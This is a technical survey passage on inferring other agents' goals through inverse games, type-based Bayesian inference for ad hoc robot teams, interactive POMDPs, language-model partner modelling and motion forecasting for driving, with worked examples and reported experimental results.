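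Earlier inverse-game methods put the measured motion directly into the first-order conditions and chose the weights that came closest to satisfying them. This works well with perfect measurements, and the observer can solve for each agent separately because the other agents' actions are known, but noise makes it unreliable. Peters and colleagues compared this approach with the new method on 880 noisy recordings of two simulated cars avoiding each other. The older method returned weights that made the game unsolvable in 104 cases when the sensors measured everything about the cars' motion, and in 218 when they didn't measure speed. The new method had no such failures.

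The new method also works better early in an interaction. In one test, a car turns left early to avoid a car it will meet later. The older method uses only the steps observed so far, when the cars are still well apart, so it can explain the turn only as an extreme dislike of being near other vehicles, and it predicts that the cars will quickly drive away from each other. The new method includes future steps in the equilibrium, so it correctly explains the turn as the result of a modest dislike of closeness and the coming encounter. With 5 observed steps, it predicted motion better than the older method did with 15.

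### Differentiating through a game solver

A *game solver* is a program that takes the agents' objectives and computes an equilibrium. An observer could run one with many guesses about the objectives and keep the guess that fits best, but this becomes very slow as the number of unknowns grows. The search is faster if the observer knows how a small change in a guess would shift the equilibrium, because the observer can then adjust the guess in the direction that improves the fit.

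Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, obtained this information with the implicit function theorem. Write the equilibrium conditions as F(z, θ) = 0, where z is the equilibrium. If θ changes slightly, z must change by just enough to keep F at zero, so

dz/dθ = −(∂F/∂z)⁻¹ × ∂F/∂θ

For the conveyor, this works out as follows:

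| | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ rises by 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| d₂ rises by 1 | −0.25 | +0.75 |

If robot 1 wanted to feed one more part a minute, it would feed 0.75 more and robot 2 would feed 0.25 less. An observer can use these numbers to correct a wrong guess. Suppose it begins by assuming that the robots want the rates at which they run, 3 and 4. It solves the game, compares the result with the observed rates, and moves its guess in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest (here with a step size of 1):

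| Round | Guess for d₁, d₂ | Equilibrium rates | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4 | 2.5, 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.5, 4.5 | 2.75, 3.75 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 3.75, 4.75 | 2.875, 3.875 | 0.031 |
| Limit | 4, 5 | 3, 4 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues' solver also handles hard limits, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance between cars. A limit has no effect on small changes if the agent is far from it, and stays in force if the agent is pressing against it, so the calculation can treat the two cases separately. The derivative is undefined at the exact boundary between these cases, but no run reached that boundary in 100 tests.

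The solver was tested on a simulated car joining a busy road from a ramp. It was not given the other drivers' preferred lanes and speeds. The table gives the number of collisions in 100 trials.

| How the merging car predicts the others | 3 cars | 5 cars | 7 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' solver | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Peters and colleagues' 2021 method, without hard limits | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Game with objectives guessed from each car's first lane and speed | 0 | 5 | 8 |
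| Each car keeps its current velocity | 28 | 44 | 43 |

Most of the improvement came from treating the other drivers as agents that react. Even the crude guess about their objectives prevented most of the collisions that occurred with the constant-velocity forecast. Inferring the objectives helped further in heavier traffic. However, all the other cars were following equilibrium plans from a game solver, which favours any method that assumes they do.

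Liu and colleagues also ran the method on a wheeled robot that followed another robot, and then a person, without being told where either was going. It inferred their destinations, avoided collisions and computed each plan in 0.035 seconds on average.

### One best estimate or a full belief

Maximum likelihood returns a single set of objectives, even when the observations fit several equally well. A car approaching a junction may move the same way whether it will turn left or go straight. The squared error is then almost the same for both goals, and the answer can depend on where the search started.

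A Bayesian observer keeps a probability distribution over the possible objectives, starting from a prior such as how often drivers turn left at a junction. This is difficult in a game because calculating the probability of the observations under each objective requires solving for an equilibrium. One approach tracks many guesses and solves a game for each. Another solves fewer games but can represent only beliefs with a single peak, so it can't represent "left or straight". The peak may fall between the two roads, where no driver would go.

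Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, do most of the computation in advance, by training a *variational autoencoder*. This is a pair of neural networks. An encoder converts an observation into a probability distribution over short codes, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the observation from a code drawn from that distribution. The codes normally have no particular meaning. Jain and colleagues give part of the result a meaning by placing a game solver inside the decoder:

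observed motion → code → other driver's goal → game solver → reconstructed motion

The only way for the networks to reconstruct the motion is to propose a goal that would lead the solver to produce it. Training therefore requires recordings of interactions, but nobody has to label them with what the drivers intended. The training procedure maximises

E[log p(y | z)] − KL(q(z | y) ‖ p(z))

where y is the observation, z is the code, q is the encoder's distribution and p(z) is a standard normal distribution. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder when its distribution differs from the standard normal one. To improve the networks, the procedure has to know how a change in the proposed goal would alter the reconstructed motion, which is the derivative that Liu and colleagues worked out.

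Once the networks are trained, decoding random samples from the standard normal distribution gives the prior, which shows what goals drivers in the training data tend to have. Decoding samples from the encoder's distribution for a particular driver gives the belief about that driver. The distribution over codes has one peak, but the decoder can turn it into a belief with several. Sampling doesn't need the game solver, and drawing 1,000 samples takes about 7 milliseconds.

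A simulated highway test shows whether the belief is wide when it should be. One car follows another on a single-lane road, and the observer infers the rear driver's preferred speed. When the front car is faster, the rear car can travel at its preferred speed, and the belief narrows to the right value. When the front car is slower and blocks the rear one, as with the driver behind the lorry, the belief correctly stays broad, with two peaks close to those of the prior.

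### The junction experiment

In Jain and colleagues' main test, a robot car at a simulated junction meets an oncoming car that is equally likely to turn left across the robot's path or go straight. The robot infers the other car's destination from its position and heading over the last 15 time steps, and plans its own route.

The researchers compared five ways of using this information. Two used the new method. In one of these, the robot planned for the whole belief with a contingency plan, whose first part is the same for both possibilities. In the other, it planned for only the most probable goal. Two more used maximum likelihood, starting the search either at a random goal or at one drawn from the learned prior. The last drew a goal from the prior and ignored the other car's behaviour.

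The table shows collision rates in trials where the other car turned left. The study counted a collision whenever the cars came closer than they ever did in trials where the robot knew the other car's goal, so some of the counted collisions may have been near misses.

| What the robot plans for | Other car reaches the junction first | Robot reaches it first |
|---|---|---|
| Whole belief | 0.0% | 0.86% |
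| Most probable goal | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, random start | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, start from prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| Goal drawn from prior, no inference | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Maximum likelihood estimation was hardly safer than ignoring the other car's behaviour. In the run described in detail, the estimate that the other car would go straight fitted the observations perfectly, and the robot committed to crossing. By the time the estimate changed, the robot could no longer avoid a collision.

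The benefit of planning for the whole belief, rather than its most probable goal, is less certain. The percentages in the first column are consistent with about 129 trials, in which case 0.78% is a single collision. The second column is better evidence because it appears to cover several hundred trials. In those trials, planning for the most probable goal sometimes led both cars to enter the junction and then brake. Planning for the whole belief was sometimes slightly too cautious when the other car went straight.

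### Adding camera images

A car that has just come into view has no past movement to analyse, but its appearance may hint at its goals. Jain and colleagues extended the method to use an image of the other car together with its motion. A pretrained neural network reduces the image to 768 numbers, and the autoencoder learns how these relate to the goals that explain the cars' motion.

In one test, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, with colour standing in for something like a turn signal. The robot could then infer the other car's goal from the first image. In trials where the other car turned left and arrived first, the collision rate fell from 1.57% when the robot used motion alone to 0.0% when it also used images. The robot also did much less unnecessary steering when the other car was going straight.

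A second test used a weaker clue. One vehicle in five was a truck, which could not turn left because of a height limit, while cars were equally likely to turn left or go straight. An observer that sees a truck can therefore be sure it will go straight, but one that sees a car should raise the probability of a left turn only from 0.4 to 0.5. The images again reduced steering when a truck approached. The collision rate with left-turning cars fell from 1.73% to 0.58%, but that is probably a difference of only about two collisions in 500 simulations and could be due to chance.

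The clues in these tests were perfectly reliable. On a real road, some drivers signal left but go straight, and the network would have to learn from its training data how often this happens.

### How far ahead an agent looks

Two drivers with the same goal and the same dislike of braking may still behave differently if one plans further ahead. That driver slows down well before a busy junction, while the other brakes late. An observer that assumes both plan equally far ahead may mistake the late braking for aggression.

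*Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (Armstrong, Park and colleagues, 2024) adds a discount factor γ to each agent's objective, multiplying a cost *t* steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 1, the agent weights every step equally. With γ = 0.8, a cost ten steps ahead counts about a tenth as much as an immediate one. The observer infers γ along with the other unknowns by differentiating through the game solver.

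Estimating the agents' discount factors reduced the error in predicted paths by more than 33% on average, compared with a method that fixed γ at 1. One test simulated two short-sighted delivery robots crossing a junction diagonally. Because the robots' situations were symmetric, many pairs of similar discount factors above about 0.5 produced nearly the same paths. To deal with this, the researchers added a mild preference for higher discount factors.

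Another test used a drone recording of two cars and two pedestrians at a junction in Aachen, Germany. Inferring foresight again improved the predictions, but some error remained even when the researchers added no noise to the recording. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this error to differences between human decision-making and the model. The recording covers a single encounter of about six seconds, but it is more informative about human behaviour than simulations in which every agent follows the solver's assumptions.

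### What the method assumes

An inverse game assumes that the observed agents are close to an equilibrium. If they are not, it still returns objectives, but these may predict the agents' next actions poorly. In *Aerial GRIPPER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a drone that catches a fleeing wheeled robot. Their method assumes that the target knows the drone's objective and responds with an equilibrium strategy. When a real target doesn't behave this way, they advise treating the inferred objective as the best rational approximation to its behaviour. They also note that a target that evades badly is usually easier to catch. In traffic, however, an irrational driver is more dangerous than a rational one.

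Many of these methods also assume that each agent chooses all its actions at the start, without planning to react to what it learns later. Recomputing the actions every fraction of a second makes this assumption more realistic. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) instead infers objectives from equilibria in which each agent's action depends on the current situation.

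A game can also have several equilibria, as with the two drivers on the unmarked road. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) avoids this by modelling agents' choices as partly random, in a way that gives each set of objectives only one equilibrium.

The observer must also know the form of the costs. On the conveyor, it knew that the shared penalty had a weight of 0.5. If it did not, a weight of 0 would imply that the robots wanted 3 and 4, and a weight of 1 that they wanted 5 and 6. Both would fit the observed rates perfectly. Seeing robot 1 speed up to 4.33 after robot 2 stopped would settle the matter, since only a weight of 0.5 fits both observations. But an observer can't always wait for such a change, and *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that recovering the exact objective from one fixed pair of policies can be impossible. (In electricity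 markets, where researchers use similar inverse methods, the market rules reveal much of the form of each participant's payoff.)

Wrong objectives can still give good short-term forecasts, because different weights can produce almost the same motion over a short period. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a method like that of Peters and colleagues estimated the target's weights much less accurately than Chen and colleagues' own method, but predicted the target's path with an average error of 2.9 millimetres, compared with 8.1. An observer may not need the right objective just to avoid a collision in the next second, but it does need it to predict how the agent will respond to a new situation.

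### What it costs to compute

Computation time grows quickly with the number of agents. Liu and colleagues' solver took 0.08 seconds per step with three cars, 0.29 with five and 0.68 with seven. The simulation advanced in steps of 0.1 seconds, so the solver was fast enough only with three cars. Using a neural network to make the first guess reduced the time for seven cars by more than 60%, with little loss of performance.

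Chen and colleagues sped up the search by approximating the matrix inverse, the part of the derivative that takes the most computation, in a series of small steps. With two agents, each update took 20 milliseconds, compared with 29 when they computed the inverse in full and 79 for a method like that of Peters and colleagues. The drone caught its simulated target in every trial. When its predictions were based on the target keeping a constant velocity, each update took 15 milliseconds, but the drone succeeded in only 58% of trials.

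Jain and colleagues' networks are fast in use because they are trained beforehand, which takes about 14 hours on a 32-core computer. After inferring the other driver's goal, the robot still has to solve a game to plan its own route. The networks would also probably need new training data for a junction with a different layout or different driving habits.

A Bayesian observer can avoid solving games during inference if it can measure the agents' control inputs as well as their motion. Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche (2026), in *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, write the equilibrium conditions so that the unknown weights appear only in linear equations. Each new measurement then updates the belief by a short formula, as in ordinary linear regression, without storing past data. Measuring control inputs is practical when a person and a machine share the same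 controls, but much harder with a stranger's car. The belief over the weights is also a normal distribution, which has a single peak, so it would not suit a driver who might turn left or go straight.

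## Robot teams: matching an unfamiliar partner to known types of behaviour

Solving an inverse game takes time, and the answer depends on the other agent being close to an equilibrium. A warehouse robot may be able to avoid both problems if most of the machines it meets run one of a few control programs. It can then store a model of each program and work out which one it is facing.

Researchers call this *type-based inference*. Each type gives a probability for every action the other robot might take next, given everything that has happened so far. According to Albrecht and Stone, engineers can write types by hand, learn them from recorded behaviour or reuse them from earlier encounters. Because a type specifies how the other robot reacts, the observer can predict responses to actions the observer hasn't tried yet.

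### Two robots in a corridor

The observer gives each type θ a prior probability and updates it with Bayes' rule after every action. After *t* actions, the belief is

P(θ | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(θ) × π₁(a₁ | θ) × … × πₜ(aₜ | θ)

where each π is the probability that the type gave to that action, in light of what had happened by then.

Suppose an observer robot and an unfamiliar robot approach a corridor that is too narrow for them to pass each other. The unfamiliar robot belongs to one of two equally common types. One type yields in corridors and slows down in 70% of time steps as it approaches. The other type never yields and slows down in only 10%. Compared with waiting, the observer saves 10 seconds by entering first if the other robot yields, but loses 40 if it doesn't, because the observer then has to reverse out. If *p* is the probability the observer assigns to the other robot yielding, the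 expected gain from entering is 10p − 40(1 − p) seconds.

| Other robot's action | Probability if it yields | Probability if it doesn't | Belief that it yields | Expected gain from entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.50 | −15 s |
| Keeps its speed | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 | −27.5 s |
| Slows down | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.70 | −5 s |
| Slows down | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.94 | +7.1 s |

After the second action, the other robot will probably yield, but entering would still lose five seconds on average. Given the probability of each type, the best response is to wait for one more observation.

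*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses a general version of this method, called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). A robot using HBA plans several steps ahead and takes into account how future observations would change its belief. It might therefore edge forward to see whether the other robot slows down, without needing a separate rule for experimenting. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps.

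### Joining a team without prior agreement

Type-based inference became popular in research on *ad hoc teamwork*, in which a robot joins others without agreeing beforehand how to work together. The partners usually share its goal and have no reason to mislead it, but they may not share a language. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues turned it into a challenge to build an agent that works efficiently and robustly with teammates it has never met.

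In one test, researchers start with a team that can already do the task and replace a randomly chosen member with the newcomer. They repeat this with many teams and tasks, then add up the newcomer's scores to compare it with other newcomers. The result applies only to the pool of teammates used in the test.

Stone and colleagues also suggested "pick-up" games at RoboCup, the annual robot soccer competition, in which robots from different laboratories would play on the same side. RoboCup has held such drop-in matches since 2013. A good newcomer would notice that nobody was in goal and take that position, or go to the ball more often if its teammates were weak.

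A newcomer can also teach its partner. Stone and Kraus studied a case in which two agents take turns choosing among three slot machines. Suppose the machines pay 10, 8 and 5 on average, and only the newcomer can use the first. The partner has tried each of the others once, and got 4 from the better one and 5 from the worse one. It always chooses the machine with the higher average so far, so it will stay with the worse one. The newcomer can give up one turn on the best machine to demonstrate the second, at an average cost of 2. If that turn pays 8, the partner's average for the second machine rises to 6, and the partner switches to it. The partner then earns 3 more per turn, on average, for as long as it stays with that machine. To plan such a demonstration, the newcomer has to know the partner's rule for choosing, which is the kind of knowledge a type provides.

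Barrett and colleagues tested type-based inference in a pursuit game, in which agents on a grid chase a moving prey. For each future it simulated, their planner drew a type for every teammate from its current belief. Albrecht and Stone report that an agent joining the team could do well even when its teammates' true types were missing from its library, as long as the library included similar ones. *RecBayes* (2025) presents a method for robots that can see only part of their surroundings. Unlike some earlier methods, it never needs to observe the full situation or the teammates' actions, even during training.

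The partners in such tests are often less varied than real strangers would be. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that they are mostly simple hand-written rules or trained policies that no longer learn, and that the vast majority of studies give every agent the same reward. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) points out that in standard benchmarks a robot may fail with a new partner simply because the partner leads it into situations absent from its training, not because it failed to coordinate. It also reports that even strong methods struggle when partners have to develop a convention during the task.

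### When the belief finds the right type

Albrecht and colleagues tested HBA in 78 simple two-player games. In 57 of them, the players preferred different outcomes. HBA had a library of ten types, which always included the partner's true type. It often identified that type within 3 to 5 rounds, and in most cases within 20.

Even so, the prior affected HBA's payoffs long after the belief had settled, because different priors led to different first moves and the partner adapted to them. HBA consistently earned more when its prior favoured the types it could do best against than when it treated every type as equally likely at the start, even though the prior had no influence on the partner's true type.

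Albrecht and colleagues proved that HBA's predictions eventually become correct if the partner keeps to one type, the library contains that type, and every type in the library starts with a probability above zero. The proof extends an older result from game theory.

HBA can make correct predictions without ever being sure of the type. For example, a partner might cooperate as long as the observer does. If the observer fails to cooperate, the partner stops cooperating for good with a probability of 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its type. An observer that always cooperates will never learn which type it has met. If it fails once and the partner stops immediately, its belief in the 0.5 type rises from 0.5 to 0.83. The belief then stays at 0.83, because both types behave identically from then on.

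Multiplying probabilities also fails when the partner changes type. Suppose one type always goes left, another always goes right, and the partner switches between them at random. The first left turn reduces the probability of "always right" to zero and the first right turn does the same to "always left", so after both turns the belief is undefined.

Albrecht and colleagues show that adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them solves this case. If the partner spends half its time as each type, the belief approaches 0.5 for both. But adding can give the wrong answer for a partner that never changes. If the partner always goes left, and the only other type in the library goes left half the time, the sums after ten steps are 10 and 5. The belief in the true type is then only 2/3 and never rises further, whereas multiplying gives 0.999 after the same ten steps. Adding is sure to work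 in the long run only if the types stop choosing the same actions and stop acting at random.

Both versions treat the partners' types as independent, so they would miss a pattern such as exactly one of two robots always yielding. An observer can track combinations of types instead, but with ten types and three partners it would need 1,000 probabilities rather than 30.

### When wrong types still work

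A library will rarely contain an unfamiliar partner's exact policy, but a wrong type does no harm if it leads the observer to the correct action. In one of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, the observer needs to match its partner's direction only once. The partner alternates between left and right, starting with left. The library contains one type that always chooses right and another that repeats "left, right, right". Each predicts the partner correctly only about half the time, but both predict "right" on the second step, so the observer succeeds by then regardless of which type it considers more likely.

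If the library instead contains only "right, left, right, left", the prediction is wrong at every step. The observer expects to succeed each time, but it always chooses the opposite direction from its partner and never finishes. Adding a model that learns from the partner's actions would end this repeated mismatch.

Albrecht and colleagues also give a condition under which an observer using the wrong types is just as likely to finish within any given number of steps as one using the true types. The condition, called *probabilistic bisimulation*, is that the interaction moves between equivalent situations with the same probabilities under either set of types. Software can check this, but only if the true types are known. A designer can therefore use the check to test a library against partners they can specify, but not against complete strangers.

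The observer can't tell from its belief that every type in the library is wrong, because the belief only compares types with one another. Suppose the other robot in the corridor never yields but has a faulty wheel that slows it down half the time. After ten steps, five of them slow, the observer assigns a probability of 0.99 to the yielding type and drives in. Albrecht and colleagues proposed a statistical test that the observer can run during the interaction to guard against such errors. The observer generates the actions that its hypothesis would have produced and compares them with the real ones. If the difference is too large to be chance, the observer rejects the hypothesis and can switch to a cautious default.

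### Partners that reason about the observer

A partner may also be trying to predict the observer. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) developed *interactive POMDPs* for this situation. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes a single agent that can't observe the state of the world directly and so acts on a belief about it.

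In one example game, a player faces two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger that costs the player 100. On each turn, the player can open a door or pay 1 to listen for a growl, which seems to come from the correct side 85% of the time. One growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.85. On the last turn, opening the right-hand door is worthwhile only if this probability is above 0.9, which takes two growls from the left (0.97).

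Now add a second player, who may open a door between growls and so change where the tiger is. An ordinary POMDP can represent this only as noise, for example by assuming that each door opens with a probability of 0.1 per turn. An interactive POMDP adds the other player to the things about which the first player is uncertain:

interactive state = (state of the world, model of the other agent)

The simplest models of another agent are fixed rules such as fictitious play. *Intentional* models give the other agent beliefs and preferences and assume that it acts rationally on them. Those beliefs can include a model of the agent doing the modelling, which can include a model of the other agent, and so on without end. In general, a computer can therefore only approximate the solution.

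In practice, designers stop the reasoning at a fixed level. A level-0 agent treats others as noise, a level-1 agent assumes its partner is at level 0, and a level-2 agent assumes its partner is at level 1. In the corridor, a level-0 robot might enter. A level-1 robot would wait because it expects its partner to enter, and a level-2 robot would enter because it expects its partner to wait.

A level-1 robot and a level-2 robot will therefore pass smoothly. Two level-1 robots will wait for each other, and two level-2 robots will block the corridor just as two level-0 robots would. An extra level helps only when it suits the partner. (Reciprocal collision avoidance escapes this problem by having both robots follow the same rule.)

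The amount of computation grows quickly because the agent has to solve a planning problem for every model its partner might fit, and each of those problems requires solving another for every model the partner might have of the agent. With ten possible models at each level, a level-2 agent has 100 problems to solve at the bottom of the recursion and a level-3 agent has 1,000. With three partners instead of one, they have 900 and 27,000. Each problem also grows with the number of turns. The single-player tiger game has three actions and two possible sounds, so there are 216 possible sequences over three turns and 46,656 over six.

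The belief is also hard to represent, because it assigns probabilities to another agent's probabilities. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, replace it with a random sample of possible beliefs at each level. This reduces the computation needed to track beliefs, but not the number of policies to consider.

The experiments that found no significant benefit beyond level two used games such as repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiation. Matching the partner's depth of reasoning may be more useful than adding levels. In *TOM2VEC*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model agent that estimated how deeply its partner was reasoning and adjusted its own depth to suit. In Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two cooks share the work, it averaged 98.9 points, compared with 94.7 for an agent with no explicit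 partner model.

### Recent partner models

Several recent methods build a model of the partner without exchanging messages. One uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts both to observe what it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) gives such an agent separate representations of its own beliefs and its partner's. At each step, the agent simulates what its partner is likely to do and then plans its response.

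In one test, two agents had to swap opposite corners of a 3 × 3 grid, where the shortest route for both ran through the centre. Without partner models, they collided there and got stuck. When one had a partner model, it predicted the other's route and went around. In another test, both agents knew of a single apple, and the agent with the partner model went to search elsewhere.

The agent knew its partner's goal from the start and used a fixed model of the partner, so the partner was not unfamiliar. The partner did not reason about the agent in return. Pitliya and colleagues present these runs as a proof of concept, report no statistics from repeated trials, and note that computation grows exponentially with the number of agents.

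Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Think How Your Teammates Think*, trained teams of units in the strategy game StarCraft, where each unit sees only its own surroundings. A unit reconstructs part of what each teammate can see by shifting its own view to the teammate's position. It also forms a numerical summary of the teammate's likely decisions, which training improves by comparing predicted actions with real ones. The unit then uses the summaries for the teammates whose views it can reconstruct most accurately, because using too many made its decisions worse.

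In battles of eight units against nine, this method won 94.0% of the time, compared with 87.2% for QMIX, a standard method for training teams. With six units against eight, it won 67.6% of the time, while QMIX never won. On some maps it even outperformed methods in which the units exchange messages. But the teammates had trained together, so these results don't show how well a unit would work with unfamiliar partners.

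Sivakumaran and colleagues' own method, ToM2Vec, tests unfamiliar partners more directly. A language model that describes its partner's intention in words tends to commit to one interpretation. ToM2Vec trains the model to produce ten vectors that summarise the partner's probable thinking and can represent several possibilities at once. During training, the partner is a copy of the same model, Qwen3-8B. The procedure takes ten vectors from the partner's internal processing as it reasons and trains the first model to predict them from its own point of view. In use, the model has no access to its partner's reasoning.

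The table compares ToM2Vec with the original model and with a version trained to describe its partner's reasoning in words. In Decrypto, one player gives a teammate clues to a secret code while an opponent tries to intercept it. Hanabi is a cooperative card game where players can't see their own cards.

| Task | Original model | Describes partner in words | ToM2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked (cooperative), average score | 94.7 | 97.6 | 106.7 |
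| Hanabi (cooperative), score out of 25 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| Negotiation (mixed motives), deals reached | 62% | 64% | 71% |
| Decrypto, as the teammate | 10.4% | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| Decrypto, as the interceptor | 87.4% | 93.0% | 93.5% |

The vectors helped most in Overcooked and negotiation. For the interceptor, a description in words worked almost as well. In Overcooked, an agent told its partner's next action and intent scored 117.7, so ToM2Vec achieved about half the improvement that perfect information would have brought.

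The partners in the table used the same base model as in training. Sivakumaran and colleagues also paired ToM2Vec in Overcooked with two models not used in its training. The average score was 17.3 points higher with GPT-5.4 and about 8 points higher with Gemma-4 than when the original Qwen3-8B played with the same partners. Both partners were still language models working towards the same goal in a known game, and the researchers did not repeat this test in the competitive or mixed-motive tasks. Even with a familiar kind of partner, ToM2Vec chose the correct next action from six options only 64% of the time. It correctly identified what the partner believed the agent was trying to do 52% of the time.

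## Road traffic: learned forecasts of what other road users will do

Developers of driving systems train neural networks on recorded traffic to predict how nearby road users will move over the next few seconds, which researchers call *motion forecasting*. They learn these predictions from data because a car in a city meets thousands of road users a day, most of them people, and nobody could write out all their types in advance. In a warehouse, the machines a robot meets may run only a few control programs, so its designers can store a type for each program.

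### From a traffic scene to weighted futures

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster developed at Waymo. It predicts the next 11 seconds of motion from the *tracks* of nearby vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists (each one's position, heading, speed and size over the past five seconds), a map made of labelled line segments, and the recent states of the traffic lights.

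An encoder network condenses the inputs into a numerical summary of the scene. A decoder network then builds the future in steps of half a second, much as a language model writes text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every move on a fixed list of small displacements. It does this for eight road users at once and draws one move for each. The probability of a whole future is the product of the probabilities of its moves:

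P(future | scene) = Π p(move of agent m at step t | all agents' earlier moves, scene)

where the product runs over every agent and every step. The draws within a step are independent, but each one depends on what everyone did in the steps before. If a van starts to pull out in one sampled future, the cyclist behind it can brake half a second later in the same future.

Repeating the draw gives many different futures. For some of their measurements, Baniodeh and colleagues sampled 64 futures and grouped them into 12 weighted representative paths for each road user. If a car turned right in 48 of the 64 futures and went straight in 16, the paths turning right would have a total weight of about 0.75.

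Many other forecasters output a handful of paths directly instead of sampling them, and give each a confidence score. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents one such network, which usually produces six paths.

### Where the intention is

Some forecasters represent intention as a destination. They choose from candidate end points, such as places along the lanes ahead, and then predict a path to each one chosen. This resembles goal recognition, except that the network learns to score the candidates from recordings instead of calculating the scores from plan costs. Zhou and colleagues note that such methods depend heavily on the quality of the candidates. If the list omits the driveway a driver is heading for, no predicted path will lead there.

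In other forecasters, each path starts from a template or a set of numbers that the network has learned, and these may come to represent manoeuvres such as turning left or yielding. Waymo's sampling forecaster has no component that corresponds to an intention, so an observer can identify an intention only afterwards, when the sampled paths fall into groups.

*A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition* (2026) adds more structure. Its method, INTraJ, predicts the path a road user would ideally follow, then adjusts it for the road user's reactions to others nearby. For the driver stuck behind a lorry, the ideal path would be at 70 mph and the adjusted one at 50. The method achieved competitive accuracy on Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic.

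### Learning from one recorded future

A recording shows what a driver did, but not what else the driver might reasonably have done. The usual training method, *winner-take-all*, strongly corrects only the predicted path nearest to the recorded one, so the network learns little about the others. It often ends up predicting several nearly identical paths with similar confidence scores.

Zhou and colleagues put the predicted paths in order and make each depend on the ones before it. During training, the first path that comes close enough to the recorded one counts as correct, and all the others count as wrong. Suppose a car went straight, and the network's first path turns left while its second and third both go straight. The second path counts as correct. The third also fits the recording, but training lowers the confidence assigned to it, which pushes the network to use the third place for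 a different possibility, such as stopping.

With this change, the same network got all six paths wrong in 14.6% of cases, down from 15.0%. The closest path became about 1.4 centimetres less accurate on average, a small loss in return for slightly better coverage.

Zhou and colleagues don't require the confidence scores to add up to one, as the probabilities in a Bayesian belief must, because they consider the order of the scores sufficient for planning. But the robot at the narrow corridor needed to know how likely the other robot was to yield, not only that yielding was more likely.

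### Measuring the error

Most measures of error compare the predicted paths with the one that the road user actually took. The commonest is the *minimum average displacement error*, or minADE. It takes the average distance between each predicted path and the real one over all time steps, and keeps the smallest:

minADE = min over k of (1/T) Σ ‖predicted position of path k at t − real position at t‖

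where T is the number of time steps. The *minimum final displacement error*, minFDE, does the same for the last time step only. Both ignore the weights that the forecaster gave to its paths. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore also use a weighted error, which multiplies each path's average distance by its probability and adds up the results.

Suppose a car in a right-turn lane goes straight, as in the San Francisco crash. Two forecasters each predict both a right turn, which is off by 12 metres on average, and a straight path, which is off by 0.5 metres.

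| | Probability of turning | Probability of going straight | minADE | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 m | 10.85 m |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 m | 1.65 m |

By minADE the two are equally good, but a car that relied on the first would probably brake in the wrong place.

The *miss rate* is the share of cases in which none of the predicted paths is close enough to the real one. The limits are stricter for slow road users and for forecasts of the near future. For a vehicle travelling above about 25 mph, a forecast five seconds ahead must be within 1.8 metres sideways and 3.6 metres lengthways. The *overlap rate* is the share of cases in which the forecaster's most confident prediction shows a road user hitting something.

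*Mean average precision*, or mAP, takes confidence into account. It sorts cases by what the road user did (eight groups, including left turns, U-turns and standing still), measures how well high confidence goes with correct predictions in each group, and averages the results. Without the grouping, a forecaster could score well by predicting only straight driving well, since it makes up most traffic. However, Waymo's *Interaction Prediction*, the rules of a public forecasting contest, explains that the calculation uses only the order of the confidence scores. A forecaster can therefore win without producing reliable probabilities.

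### Two likely forecasts that can't both happen

Suppose two cars, A and B, arrive together at a junction that only one can cross at a time. In recordings of such encounters, each car goes first half the time. A forecaster that treats each car separately will correctly predict that each goes with probability 0.5. A third car, the observer, has to combine the two forecasts. If it multiplies them, it gets the probabilities in the last column of this table.

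| Outcome | Real frequency | Separate forecasts multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| A goes, B waits | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B goes, A waits | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Both go | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both wait | 0 | 0.25 |

Half of the probability is now on outcomes that never happen. The 0.25 for "both go" may make the observer brake for a collision between the other two cars. The 0.25 for "both wait" is more dangerous, because it implies a fair chance that the junction will be free.

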